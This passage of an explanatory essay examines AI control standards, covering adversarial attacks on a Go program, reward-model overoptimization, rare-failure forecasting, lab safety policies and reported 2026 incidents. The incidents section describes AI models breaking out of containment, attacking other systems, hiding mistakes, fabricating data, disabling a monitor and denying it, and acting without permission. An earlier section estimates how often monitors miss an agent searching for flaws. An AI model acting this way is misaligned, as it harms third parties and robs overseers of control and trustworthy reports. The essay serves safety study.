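| Practice on known bad positions | 91% | 512 | 6% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% | 512 | Under 5% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 | 26% |
| Different type of network | 78% | 65,536 | Not given |

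Tseng and colleagues wanted a Go program that doesn't make mistakes a human would easily avoid and that nobody can beat reliably with few resources. All three defences fell short of this standard of sufficient control, which is weaker than a guarantee that the program never loses.

The defences did make attacks harder. After computing equivalent to 1,401 days on a single graphics processor, the adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Defending against any one fixed attack also took little computing, and after nine rounds KataGo beat all of its earlier opponents. But it had trouble with opponents it hadn't met, even when a human would have found the new trick no harder to handle than the old one.

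These results, from mid-2024, may make the outlook for AI safety seem worse than it is, because the adversaries could play unlimited practice games against a copy that never learned from them or raised an alarm. But Go is also an easy case for a defender, because there are only a few hundred possible moves and the rules define exactly what counts as losing.

### Searching for a high score

A search can find flaws even when nobody means harm. When developers train a language model on human preferences, they usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then adjust the language model to get high scores from the reward model. The reward model makes mistakes, and an answer may score very highly because of one of them.

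To measure this, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human judges with a large reward model and treated its scores as the truth. The researchers used the large model's comparisons of pairs of answers to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then searched for answers that the small models scored highly and checked how the large model scored them.

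One method was to generate $n$ answers and keep the one that the small model liked best. Gao and colleagues measured how far the search had moved from the model's ordinary behaviour by a distance $d$, where

$$d^2 = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

They found that the true score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. The true score rises at first, peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and is back where it started at twice that distance. If the peak came at the best of 100 answers, for instance, all the improvement would be gone by the best of about five million. They fitted the curve to searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted what happened with 60,000. When they used reinforcement learning to search instead, the true score also rose and then fell, along a slightly different curve.

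The researchers think the fall happens mainly because the search reaches answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, for example, the reward model might keep rewarding length long after it stopped helping. Random errors would not explain the fall. If the reward model's score were the true score plus ordinary random noise, a very high score would be partly luck, but picking a higher score would still give a better answer on average.

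Gao and colleagues didn't work out exactly how the safe amount of searching depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, filled this gap. Let $M$ be the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and let $K$ be the limit on how far the search may move, measured as $d^2$. In their simplified model, the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

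$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\; K\}}.$$

Searching further helps only until $K$ reaches about $\ln M$. After that, the developer risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Increasing the data from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million only doubles this limit and raises the possible gain by about 41%. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

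So an imperfect measure can be good enough if people limit how hard a system searches against it. But these experiments measure the average quality of answers, which can fall without anything dangerous happening. Gao and colleagues also said that their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and that their formulas might fail for models that are. The 2026 experiments used small models too, so they don't show whether that happens.

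### Forecasting rare answers from small samples

A developer can't test a billion conversations before releasing a model, but she may be able to forecast the rare failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried this with models made by Anthropic. A language model has some probability of giving a harmful answer to any prompt, even one it refuses almost every time. Jones and colleagues measured this probability for a few hundred prompts, took the ten riskiest, and found that the risk of the worst prompt grows in a regular way as the number of prompts increases. This let them use the riskiest prompts in a set of 1,000 to predict how risky the worst of 100,000 would be.

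In tests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, 86% of forecasts made from 900 prompts came within a factor of ten of the true highest risk among 90,000 prompts. Across all the sample sizes tested, 72% did. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

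In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed how many failures a test can miss when it checks only one answer per request. They gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. The most likely answer from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they drew 10,000 answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of them. Qwen2.5-7B, a Chinese model, also started at 1.6% but reached 63.9%, so the usual test of one answer per request had made two different models look equally safe.

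Drawing 10,000 answers to every question takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues sampled instead from a deliberately less safe version of the model and corrected for the difference. They got similar estimates with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples, and could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers. They also found that rewording a question, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

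These methods address the problem that a billion users will meet failures that 1,000 testers won't, but not the problem of an adversary who searches for failures. Jones and colleagues assumed that the prompts people use after release resemble the ones in the test, and they note that real attackers may adapt to the model. Their forecasts also extend at most three orders of magnitude beyond their samples. A forecast can accurately predict the worst of 100,000 ordinary prompts without indicating what someone would find by searching for failures.

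### When the AI itself is the searcher

Human attackers exist, so any system open to the public has to withstand some searching for failures. Treating the AI as the attacker also assumes that its aims conflict with those of the people controlling it, that it can recognise an opportunity to act on its aims, and that it can search for such opportunities or wait for one.

If an AI's aims don't conflict with a safeguard, a flaw in the safeguard causes trouble only when the AI hits it by chance, and the ordinary failure rate is a fair guide. A conflict doesn't require malice. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the models were only being pushed towards high scores, and mistakes in the scoring were one way to get them. A safeguard that stands between an AI and a high score is in a similar position, unlike one that has nothing to do with the AI's task.

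An AI that can't recognise its opportunities will miss some and act on false ones, which would expose it. Santos-Grueiro's theorem about tests depends on an ability similar to recognising these opportunities.

The means to search may be the easiest of the three for people to restrict. Suppose that monitors have only a 1% chance of noticing each failed attempt. An agent that searches blindly and needs 1,000 attempts to find a flaw has a 0.004% chance of going unnoticed, while a well-informed agent that needs 20 attempts has an 82% chance. The monitors would also miss an agent that could practise on its own copy of the safeguard, as the Go adversaries did.

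Even when these assumptions are uncertain, they can determine most of the estimated risk. Suppose there is a 2% chance that an AI has conflicting aims and, if it does, a 25% chance that it finds and uses a serious flaw. The risk from this source is 0.5%. If tests show that ordinary accidents happen once in a million uses, and people use the system only a few times, the total risk is still about 0.5%. Worst-case analysis replaces the 2% with 100%, which is sensible for designing a safeguard but should not be treated as a forecast.

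### Christiano's minimum for rare inputs

In a 2019 post, *Worst-case guarantees*, Paul Christiano argued that a few simultaneous failures could become catastrophic if powerful models were actively undermining safeguards. He thought that in the long run people must be able to rule out such behaviour even on inputs that almost never occur.

His proposal is less demanding than it sounds, because the model only has to avoid unacceptable behavior on every input, not perform well on all of them. A model that gives a useless answer to a bizarre question would pass. The same kind of concession makes a sound list of safe programs possible.

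The obvious method is adversarial training, in which one system looks for inputs that make another misbehave, and developers train the second system on them. Some triggers are too rare for this to work. The notes *low vs high stakes alignment*, by awestover, give an example from Christiano's work of a program that will cause a catastrophe if given the solution to an extremely hard puzzle. Nobody can find the triggering input without solving the puzzle, but anyone who reads the program can see the instruction and reject the program. Christiano therefore suggested letting the adversary describe a situation in which the model would misbehave instead of producing the exact input, an approach called relaxed adversarial training.

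Tseng and colleagues suggest Christiano's plan as a way forward for Go, since in their nine-round defence the search for attacks took 18 times as much computing as the defence. The plan depends on being able to see the dangerous instruction inside the model. A neural network has no line of text to read, and backdoors like those of Goldwasser and colleagues can stay hidden even from someone who has all the parameters. The plan could still work if ordinary training doesn't hide things as thoroughly as a cryptographer can. The fallback in the notes is a fast detector that stops apparent catastrophes as they begin and is allowed a few false alarms.

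### Ordinary paranoia and better designs

Yudkowsky also drew on computer security. In *The Security Mindset*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2008) had described how people in his profession look at the world. When a toy company offered to post live ants to any customer who sent in a card, he noticed that it would post them to anyone the customer named.

MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue by Yudkowsky, divides this way of thinking into an easy half and a hard half. The easy half, "ordinary paranoia", is imagining what an attacker might do and blocking it. The hard half is finding a design that is safe for a reason that doesn't depend on having thought of every attack. For example, an ordinarily paranoid programmer guards the file that holds a website's passwords. A better design stores only scrambled versions of the passwords, which can't be used to log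 in, so a thief who gets the file gains much less.

KataGo's extra practice on bad positions was ordinary paranoia, because it blocked the known attack but left the underlying weakness in place. Yudkowsky's sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, adds that ordinary paranoia may be enough for a simple website, whose builders can copy established practice, but not for a system so new that its builders have to invent the practice themselves, as the builders of advanced AI do.

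This is good advice for building something that has an enemy, but it doesn't show that an AI will be an enemy. Someone who rejects the arguments about power-seeking can accept everything Schneier and Yudkowsky say about security and still expect most AI failures to be accidents.

### Not creating the adversary

Yudkowsky thought that designers who end up fighting their own AI have already made a mistake. A smarter opponent will probably find something they missed, so they should avoid building a system that looks for ways around them. *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes two ways to do this. Designers can give the AI aims good enough that people don't mind if its search succeeds, or they can keep it from searching in that area at all. Ensuring that a harmful search fails is only a second line of defence.

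The idea also applies to each safeguard. In *The AI must tolerate your safety measures*, Yudkowsky argues that the first question to ask about an off-switch is how to build an agent that doesn't mind people pressing it. Russell's robot, which keeps its switch working because it is unsure what people want, is one attempt at an answer.

If designers succeed in building an AI whose aims don't conflict with theirs, ordinary failure rates become meaningful again. But they need to know that they have succeeded, and good behaviour in tests is only weak evidence of an AI's aims if it might be able to recognise tests. Human attackers will also still exist. The safest course is to try to build an AI with no reason to defeat its safeguards, and to build the safeguards as though it had one. Those safeguards give some protection if the AI turns out to have a reason after all. Building them this way could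 do harm only if a safeguard gave the AI a new reason for conflict, which is the possibility that Yudkowsky's question about the off-switch is meant to identify.

### What cryptographers accept instead of perfection

Cryptographers have faced intelligent opponents for longer than AI researchers have. Another article on alignment, *ai safety mindset*, compares the difficulty of designing a safe superhuman AI to that of designing a cipher. The comparison is useful here because cryptography also has an impossibility theorem.

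In 1949 the mathematician Claude Shannon published a proof that perfect secrecy requires a key as long as the message. Perfect secrecy means that an eavesdropper who sees the encrypted message learns nothing about the original except perhaps its length, so every possible message must remain possible after she sees it. Each key decrypts the text to only one message, so there must be at least as many keys as messages. To send a one-gigabyte file this way, the two sides must agree in advance on a one-gigabyte key and never reuse it.

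Hardly anyone does this. Banks and messaging apps use keys of 128 or 256 bits, which can't give perfect secrecy for longer messages. An eavesdropper with unlimited computing power could try every key. But there are about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ keys of 128 bits, and a machine testing a billion billion every second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all.

Cryptographers didn't respond to Shannon's theorem by switching to average cases. Their standard still covers the cleverest attacker, but it limits how much computing the attacker can do and accepts a tiny chance of success. The corresponding standard for AI would be

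$$\max_{A \in \mathcal{A}} \; P(\text{harm by time } T \mid A) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of all attackers with limited resources. This is sufficient control with an opponent written into it. It is stricter than a failure rate measured on ordinary inputs and much weaker than a perfect guarantee. Nobody has proved that the ciphers in use meet the cryptographic version. People trust them because experts have attacked them in public for decades without finding a practical way through.

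Each part of this standard is much harder to specify for AI. A cryptographer can define failure exactly, for instance as an eavesdropper telling two encrypted messages apart more often than by guessing. Nobody can define harm to people so precisely. A cryptographer also states what the attacker can see and do, such as reading every encrypted message and requesting encryptions of messages she chooses. An AI agent may be able to write code, send emails, and influence the people who supervise it, and nobody has a complete list of what it could do. Cryptographers measure an attacker's resources in computing steps, but nobody can say how many steps it takes to persuade an administrator to grant access.

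Real ciphers also fail mostly in ways the definitions don't cover, such as stolen keys or programming mistakes. With AI, the definitions cover much less of the system.

Even precise definitions wouldn't be enough. Go has exact rules and an exact definition of losing, and Tseng and colleagues measured robustness much as a cryptographer would, by how much computing an attacker needs. A good cipher encrypts a message in a fraction of a second, and breaking it would take trillions of years. After nine rounds of defence, the Go program could still be beaten by an attacker using between a twentieth and a quarter of the computing used to train it. Ciphers rely on mathematical problems that seem to be hard for everyone, and nobody has found a way to base an AI's good behaviour on such a problem.

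Engineers can use this advantage to control particular actions, as with the DNA synthesiser that prints only signed sequences. An AI agent without the key has no practical way to forge a signature, however long it searches. This comes close to meeting the standard above for that one machine, though the agent could still try to persuade the person who holds the key.

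## The standard applied to deployed systems in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, the companies that build the most capable AI systems mostly promised that certain people would judge, after taking certain steps, whether the risk was low enough. They don't promise that these systems will never cause a disaster, or that the chance of one will stay below a stated number.

### Anthropic's "strong argument"

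Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, manages catastrophic risk under a voluntary policy that it first published in 2023. In earlier versions, the company committed not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI.

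Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as version 3.0 in February 2026 and has made smaller changes since. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks every leading developer should do. The whole industry should aim to keep catastrophic risks "reliably low", and each developer should show this by making a "strong argument" that its systems won't lead to certain disasters. For example, once people rely heavily on AI systems that could plausibly sabotage their work, the developer should argue that no such sabotage will make a later global catastrophe permanently and substantially more likely.

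Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself but won't guarantee it, because AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. It also won't guarantee its protections against people trying to make weapons, because attackers keep adapting.

The numbers in the policy measure what AI can do, not how risky it is. Anthropic will consider its threshold for automated research crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example of doubled speed, a year that would normally multiply effective computing by nine would multiply it by 81. Koessler and colleagues call these capability thresholds. The policy doesn't state the highest probability of catastrophe that the company would accept.

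Every three to six months, Anthropic's staff report on the risks of its models and explain whether the benefits justify those risks. The chief executive and a designated officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate. Outside review is required only if a trust that helps oversee the company asks for it, or if the report covers a model beyond the research threshold and the public version omits important information. So the standard is a judgement made by a set procedure. These judgements are getting harder. When Anthropic decided in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, it admitted that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

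Anthropic changed the policy because it thought the least careful developers would set the pace if one careful developer paused while others carried on. The policy therefore allows Anthropic to justify going ahead partly by comparing its own risks with those other companies already impose. Suppose ten companies each sell a model that could help someone make a weapon. Any one company can truthfully say that withdrawing its model would barely reduce the danger, because nine would remain. If all ten reason this way, the danger stays the same. Anthropic tries to limit this problem by requiring its board and the trust to approve any decision that depends heavily on such a comparison, and by promising to admit when a model's risk is high in absolute terms.

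Anthropic's firm commitments to delay also depend on competitors. If it alone is about to have a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make the strong argument, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors at that level can make strong arguments, it will delay until it matches their precautions. It says it may pause in other circumstances but doesn't promise to.

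In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the new version of the policy broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI considers it better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice.

### OpenAI's reviews and vetoes

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, the company doesn't deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, the risks must also be sufficiently minimized during development. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. Whether the risks are "sufficiently" minimized is again a judgement, and the people who make it decide what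 level of risk is acceptable.

After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI decided that it needed to go beyond this framework. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. Ideally these documents would be safety cases, which have to show only that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context", as Feakins, Habli and Morgan put it in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

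The guidelines are mostly about procedure. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, should each be able to veto a training run. Like layered safeguards, these vetoes add little if the managers would all miss the same flaw, which could happen if they relied on the same incomplete safety document. The guidelines also recommend counting a run's safety record in the performance reviews of the managers responsible for it, and pausing the run automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and keep records of what agents do that nobody can alter.

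The September guidelines covered only training. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public. OpenAI wrote that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", so it relies heavily on isolation and monitoring during research. It also considers it responsible to train its most advanced models without live internet access. OpenAI tests the isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. This is a much harder test than random trials, but an attacking model may overlook the same weaknesses as the model being contained, or may not try its best.

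On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that the whole industry limit how far AI may surpass human abilities. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. The first limit would concern whether the developer can reliably monitor its models.

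They suggested setting the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the $i$th of $n$ pieces of text that actually occur, its perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right).$$

A model that gives every correct piece of text a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower perplexity. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published. A limit on perplexity restricts a model's ability, so someone would still have to judge how much risk comes with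 that ability.

### What governments and other developers ask for

According to GovAI, the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses and reduces both "catastrophic" risk under the Californian law and "systemic" risk under the European one. California's definition of catastrophic risk sets thresholds for how much harm an event must cause, but not for how likely a company may let such an event become.

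In late September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its guardrails, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Requiring outside approval would be stricter than relying on a company's own review because the company would no longer make the decision, but it leaves open how much risk the third parties could approve.

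Other developers also rely on committees. When a Google DeepMind model reaches an alert threshold, internal governance bodies review and approve a response plan, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the leading developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they also set conditions for halting development if safeguards are inadequate.

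| Standard | What it requires | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before 2026 | Adequate safeguards, or no training and deployment | Judgement |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is low, and benefits that justify the risk | Judgement by a set procedure |
| OpenAI, 2025 framework | Risks "sufficiently minimized" | Judgement |
| OpenAI, September 2026 guidelines | Safety documents, vetoes, monitoring and automatic pauses | Procedure |
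| OpenAI, November 2026 proposal | Sufficient safeguards before a model passes a capability limit | Judgement triggered by a measurement |
| Florida's request to the court | Approval of guardrails by third parties | Procedure |

None of these standards requires certainty, so the impossibility theorems don't show that any of them is unattainable. But none gives a value for $\varepsilon$, which makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether a company has met its standard. One reviewer might take "reliably low" to mean one in a hundred and another one in a million.

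The companies have a reasonable excuse, because nobody could show by testing that the risk of a catastrophe is one in a million. A company could still state the number it is aiming for and use it to decide how strong its safeguards should be, as Koessler and colleagues recommend.

### Yampolskiy's answer in Seoul

Yampolskiy holds developers to a different standard. In his view, real control would mean being able to explain how a system works and to predict its specific actions as well as its general behaviour. At a session of the World Knowledge Forum in Seoul in September 2026 called "Are We Truly in Control of AI?", he answered "No, we're not", and said that people don't know what AI agents are going to do and don't fully understand how they make decisions (Viet Nam News, 2026).

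By Yampolskiy's definition of control, KataGo's developers don't control their Go program, because they can't predict its moves. They can still confine it to legal moves and switch it off. Predicting a system's actions would help people keep it from causing harm, but it isn't always necessary. An agent can't empty a bank account it has no access to. Yampolskiy himself warns people against installing an agent and giving it their email, banking and passwords. He also favours narrow tools, such as those that predict how proteins fold, because they fail in fewer ways. This advice makes sense only if control that falls short of his definition is still worth having.

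He also said that developers should bear the burden of proof: "You have to prove that under all circumstances it meets certain safety guarantees." He compared this with what people expect of cars, aircraft and medicines, but the authorities that approve those products don't require proof that they never fail. If a "guarantee" can be a limit on the probability of failure, his demand resembles Dalrymple's condition for deployment, a low probability of harm under every plausible starting condition. If it means that harm never happens, he is asking for more than those authorities require. In his papers he demands 100% safety where extinction is at stake, so for superintelligence he probably means that harm must never happen.

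He said that "there is no undo button" and wants developers not to build superintelligence until they know how to control it. He believes they never will, so he accepts that this amounts to a permanent ban, which goes further than the Statement on Superintelligence.

His answer to the session's question gets more support from what happened in 2026 than from his theorems.

### A summer of incidents

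By late September, OpenAI's systems had, without being told to, hacked or tried to breach other organisations (including US government websites), hidden their own mistakes, made up data or moved files onto the internet without permission in about a dozen incidents. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026), a New York Times investigation, also reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic had disclosed that their most advanced systems had left test environments and attacked other computers without the companies' knowledge.

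OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Employees saw failures that the company's existing evaluations had missed, and the company paused access. It then built new evaluations and monitoring based on those failures and restored limited access.

The attack on Hugging Face had taken place earlier that month. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models behaved as intended.

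On 20 September, a model in training gained limited internet access from an environment meant to prevent it. OpenAI's monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But the kill switch failed, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It has since built a central control that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

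About a week after the breach, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not one of the models in the pause. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model was less honest with users about what it had done than its predecessor. She also said it was more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools even when this might be unsafe. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business. OpenAI hopes to train future models from the same base.

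Both problems emerged from a comparison with GPT-6 Astra, which was already in use. If a company's first model isn't safe enough, later models could also fall short and still pass a test that only requires each one to be no worse than the last. On 6 October, GPT-6 Astra itself removed a monitoring safeguard during a coding task and then denied doing so, according to Business Today's *OpenAI's AI agents disabled safeguards meant to monitor them*. OpenAI treated the incident as highly critical and changed its review system to detect and block attempts to disable this kind of monitoring.

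Three days earlier, another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, had failed to send a security alert about possible misbehaviour. Its instructions were to review messages and not to send any, and it reasoned that an alert would break them. The model arguably stayed within its limits too strictly, since it put its instructions ahead of a safety duty. OpenAI found no outside party affected by either October incident.

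Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks. InfoCom reports that the company said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

### Counting failures

These incidents show that people now lose control of AI agents often enough to count the occasions. But nobody can calculate a failure rate without also knowing how many times agents stayed within their limits. A dozen incidents in 10,000 comparable tasks would be a rate of about one in 800, while a dozen in 100 million would be about one in eight million.

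The count also depends on what people include. Mowshowitz alludes to "tens of thousands of incidents" when writing about the Florida case, and wants companies to count every attempt by a model to exceed its limits, even those a safeguard stopped. That would provide the near-miss data that Koessler and colleagues call for. It would also raise the reported count without making anything more dangerous, so a rising count could reflect better monitoring.

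Some failures may have escaped notice altogether. If monitors detect a share $q$ of all incidents and have found $k$, the expected number that they missed is about

$$k\,\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

With 12 known incidents, the monitors have missed about one if they catch 90% of incidents and 12 if they catch half. Nobody knows $q$, the fraction they catch, and models that hide their mistakes make it lower.

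The incidents don't show that control must fail, because people could have prevented them. In the Times investigation, two OpenAI employees said they had warned executives months before the attacks that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly so the models could come out on time, and the employees said no extra security followed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the newspaper that the problem was "in some sense" specific to OpenAI, which seemed to have had very bad security and sloppy training.

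They are better evidence for premises like Carlsmith's, which are about what developers will do. Deadlines led a company to run tests that its own employees thought unsafe, and a proof that safe designs exist would not have changed the deadlines.

The incidents also can't show that people will recover from future failures. Even if people had fully recovered from all 12, this record alone couldn't rule out that one failure in five would be permanent. If 22% of such failures were impossible to recover from, there would still be about a 5% chance of 12 recoveries in a row. There are other reasons to think the share of permanent failures is much lower for today's systems, which would struggle to keep control of anything important, but those reasons will weaken as the systems become more capable.

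### Missing control, or failures caught and corrected

OpenAI did not have sufficient control in the summer of 2026, at least for the narrow aim of keeping research agents inside their permitted limits. It would not have stopped training its best models if it had been satisfied with its safeguards. Its tests missed important failures, its kill switch didn't work when needed, and an agent removed a monitor shortly after training resumed under stronger controls.

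None of the incidents came close to a catastrophe, so they don't show that the risk of one exceeded an acceptable level. An agent that probes a website has escaped control in a way that matters, but the companies' standards mainly concern much rarer and larger harms.

The more hopeful reading is that people noticed the failures, stopped the systems and made such failures harder to repeat. In July, the agents acted for days before anyone noticed, whereas in September OpenAI detected the breach within minutes. The company also replayed the records of the July attack through its newer monitors, which raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors.

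The replay is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the newer monitors after studying the attack, and the agents in the records didn't know about them, so new agents might behave differently. The comparison between July and September involves only two cases. Both also left people time to respond, and this reading depends most on that time. A warning within 15 minutes is very useful if the harm takes 30 hours, but useless if it takes five minutes.

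The security researcher Sean Heelan, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objects to tolerating any incidents. He describes OpenAI's position as "our training must go ahead, and we will try to minimise incidents". He thinks companies should train this way only if they can guarantee that they won't interfere with other people's systems, and that the difficulty of guaranteeing this is their problem. Mowshowitz would accept some expected damage if it were bounded and the company could and did pay for it, but not if the damage might be unbounded.

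Heelan's demand is much narrower than a guarantee that AI will never do harm. A company can come close to meeting it by training models on computers with no connection to the outside world. OpenAI's decision to train without live internet access is a step in this direction, and it means the models miss whatever they would have learned online, just as a sound list of programs excludes some harmless ones. But the September breach happened in an environment that was already supposed to be closed, so the guarantee would depend on the isolation holding. It would also end when the company released the model, because people want agents that can use the internet.
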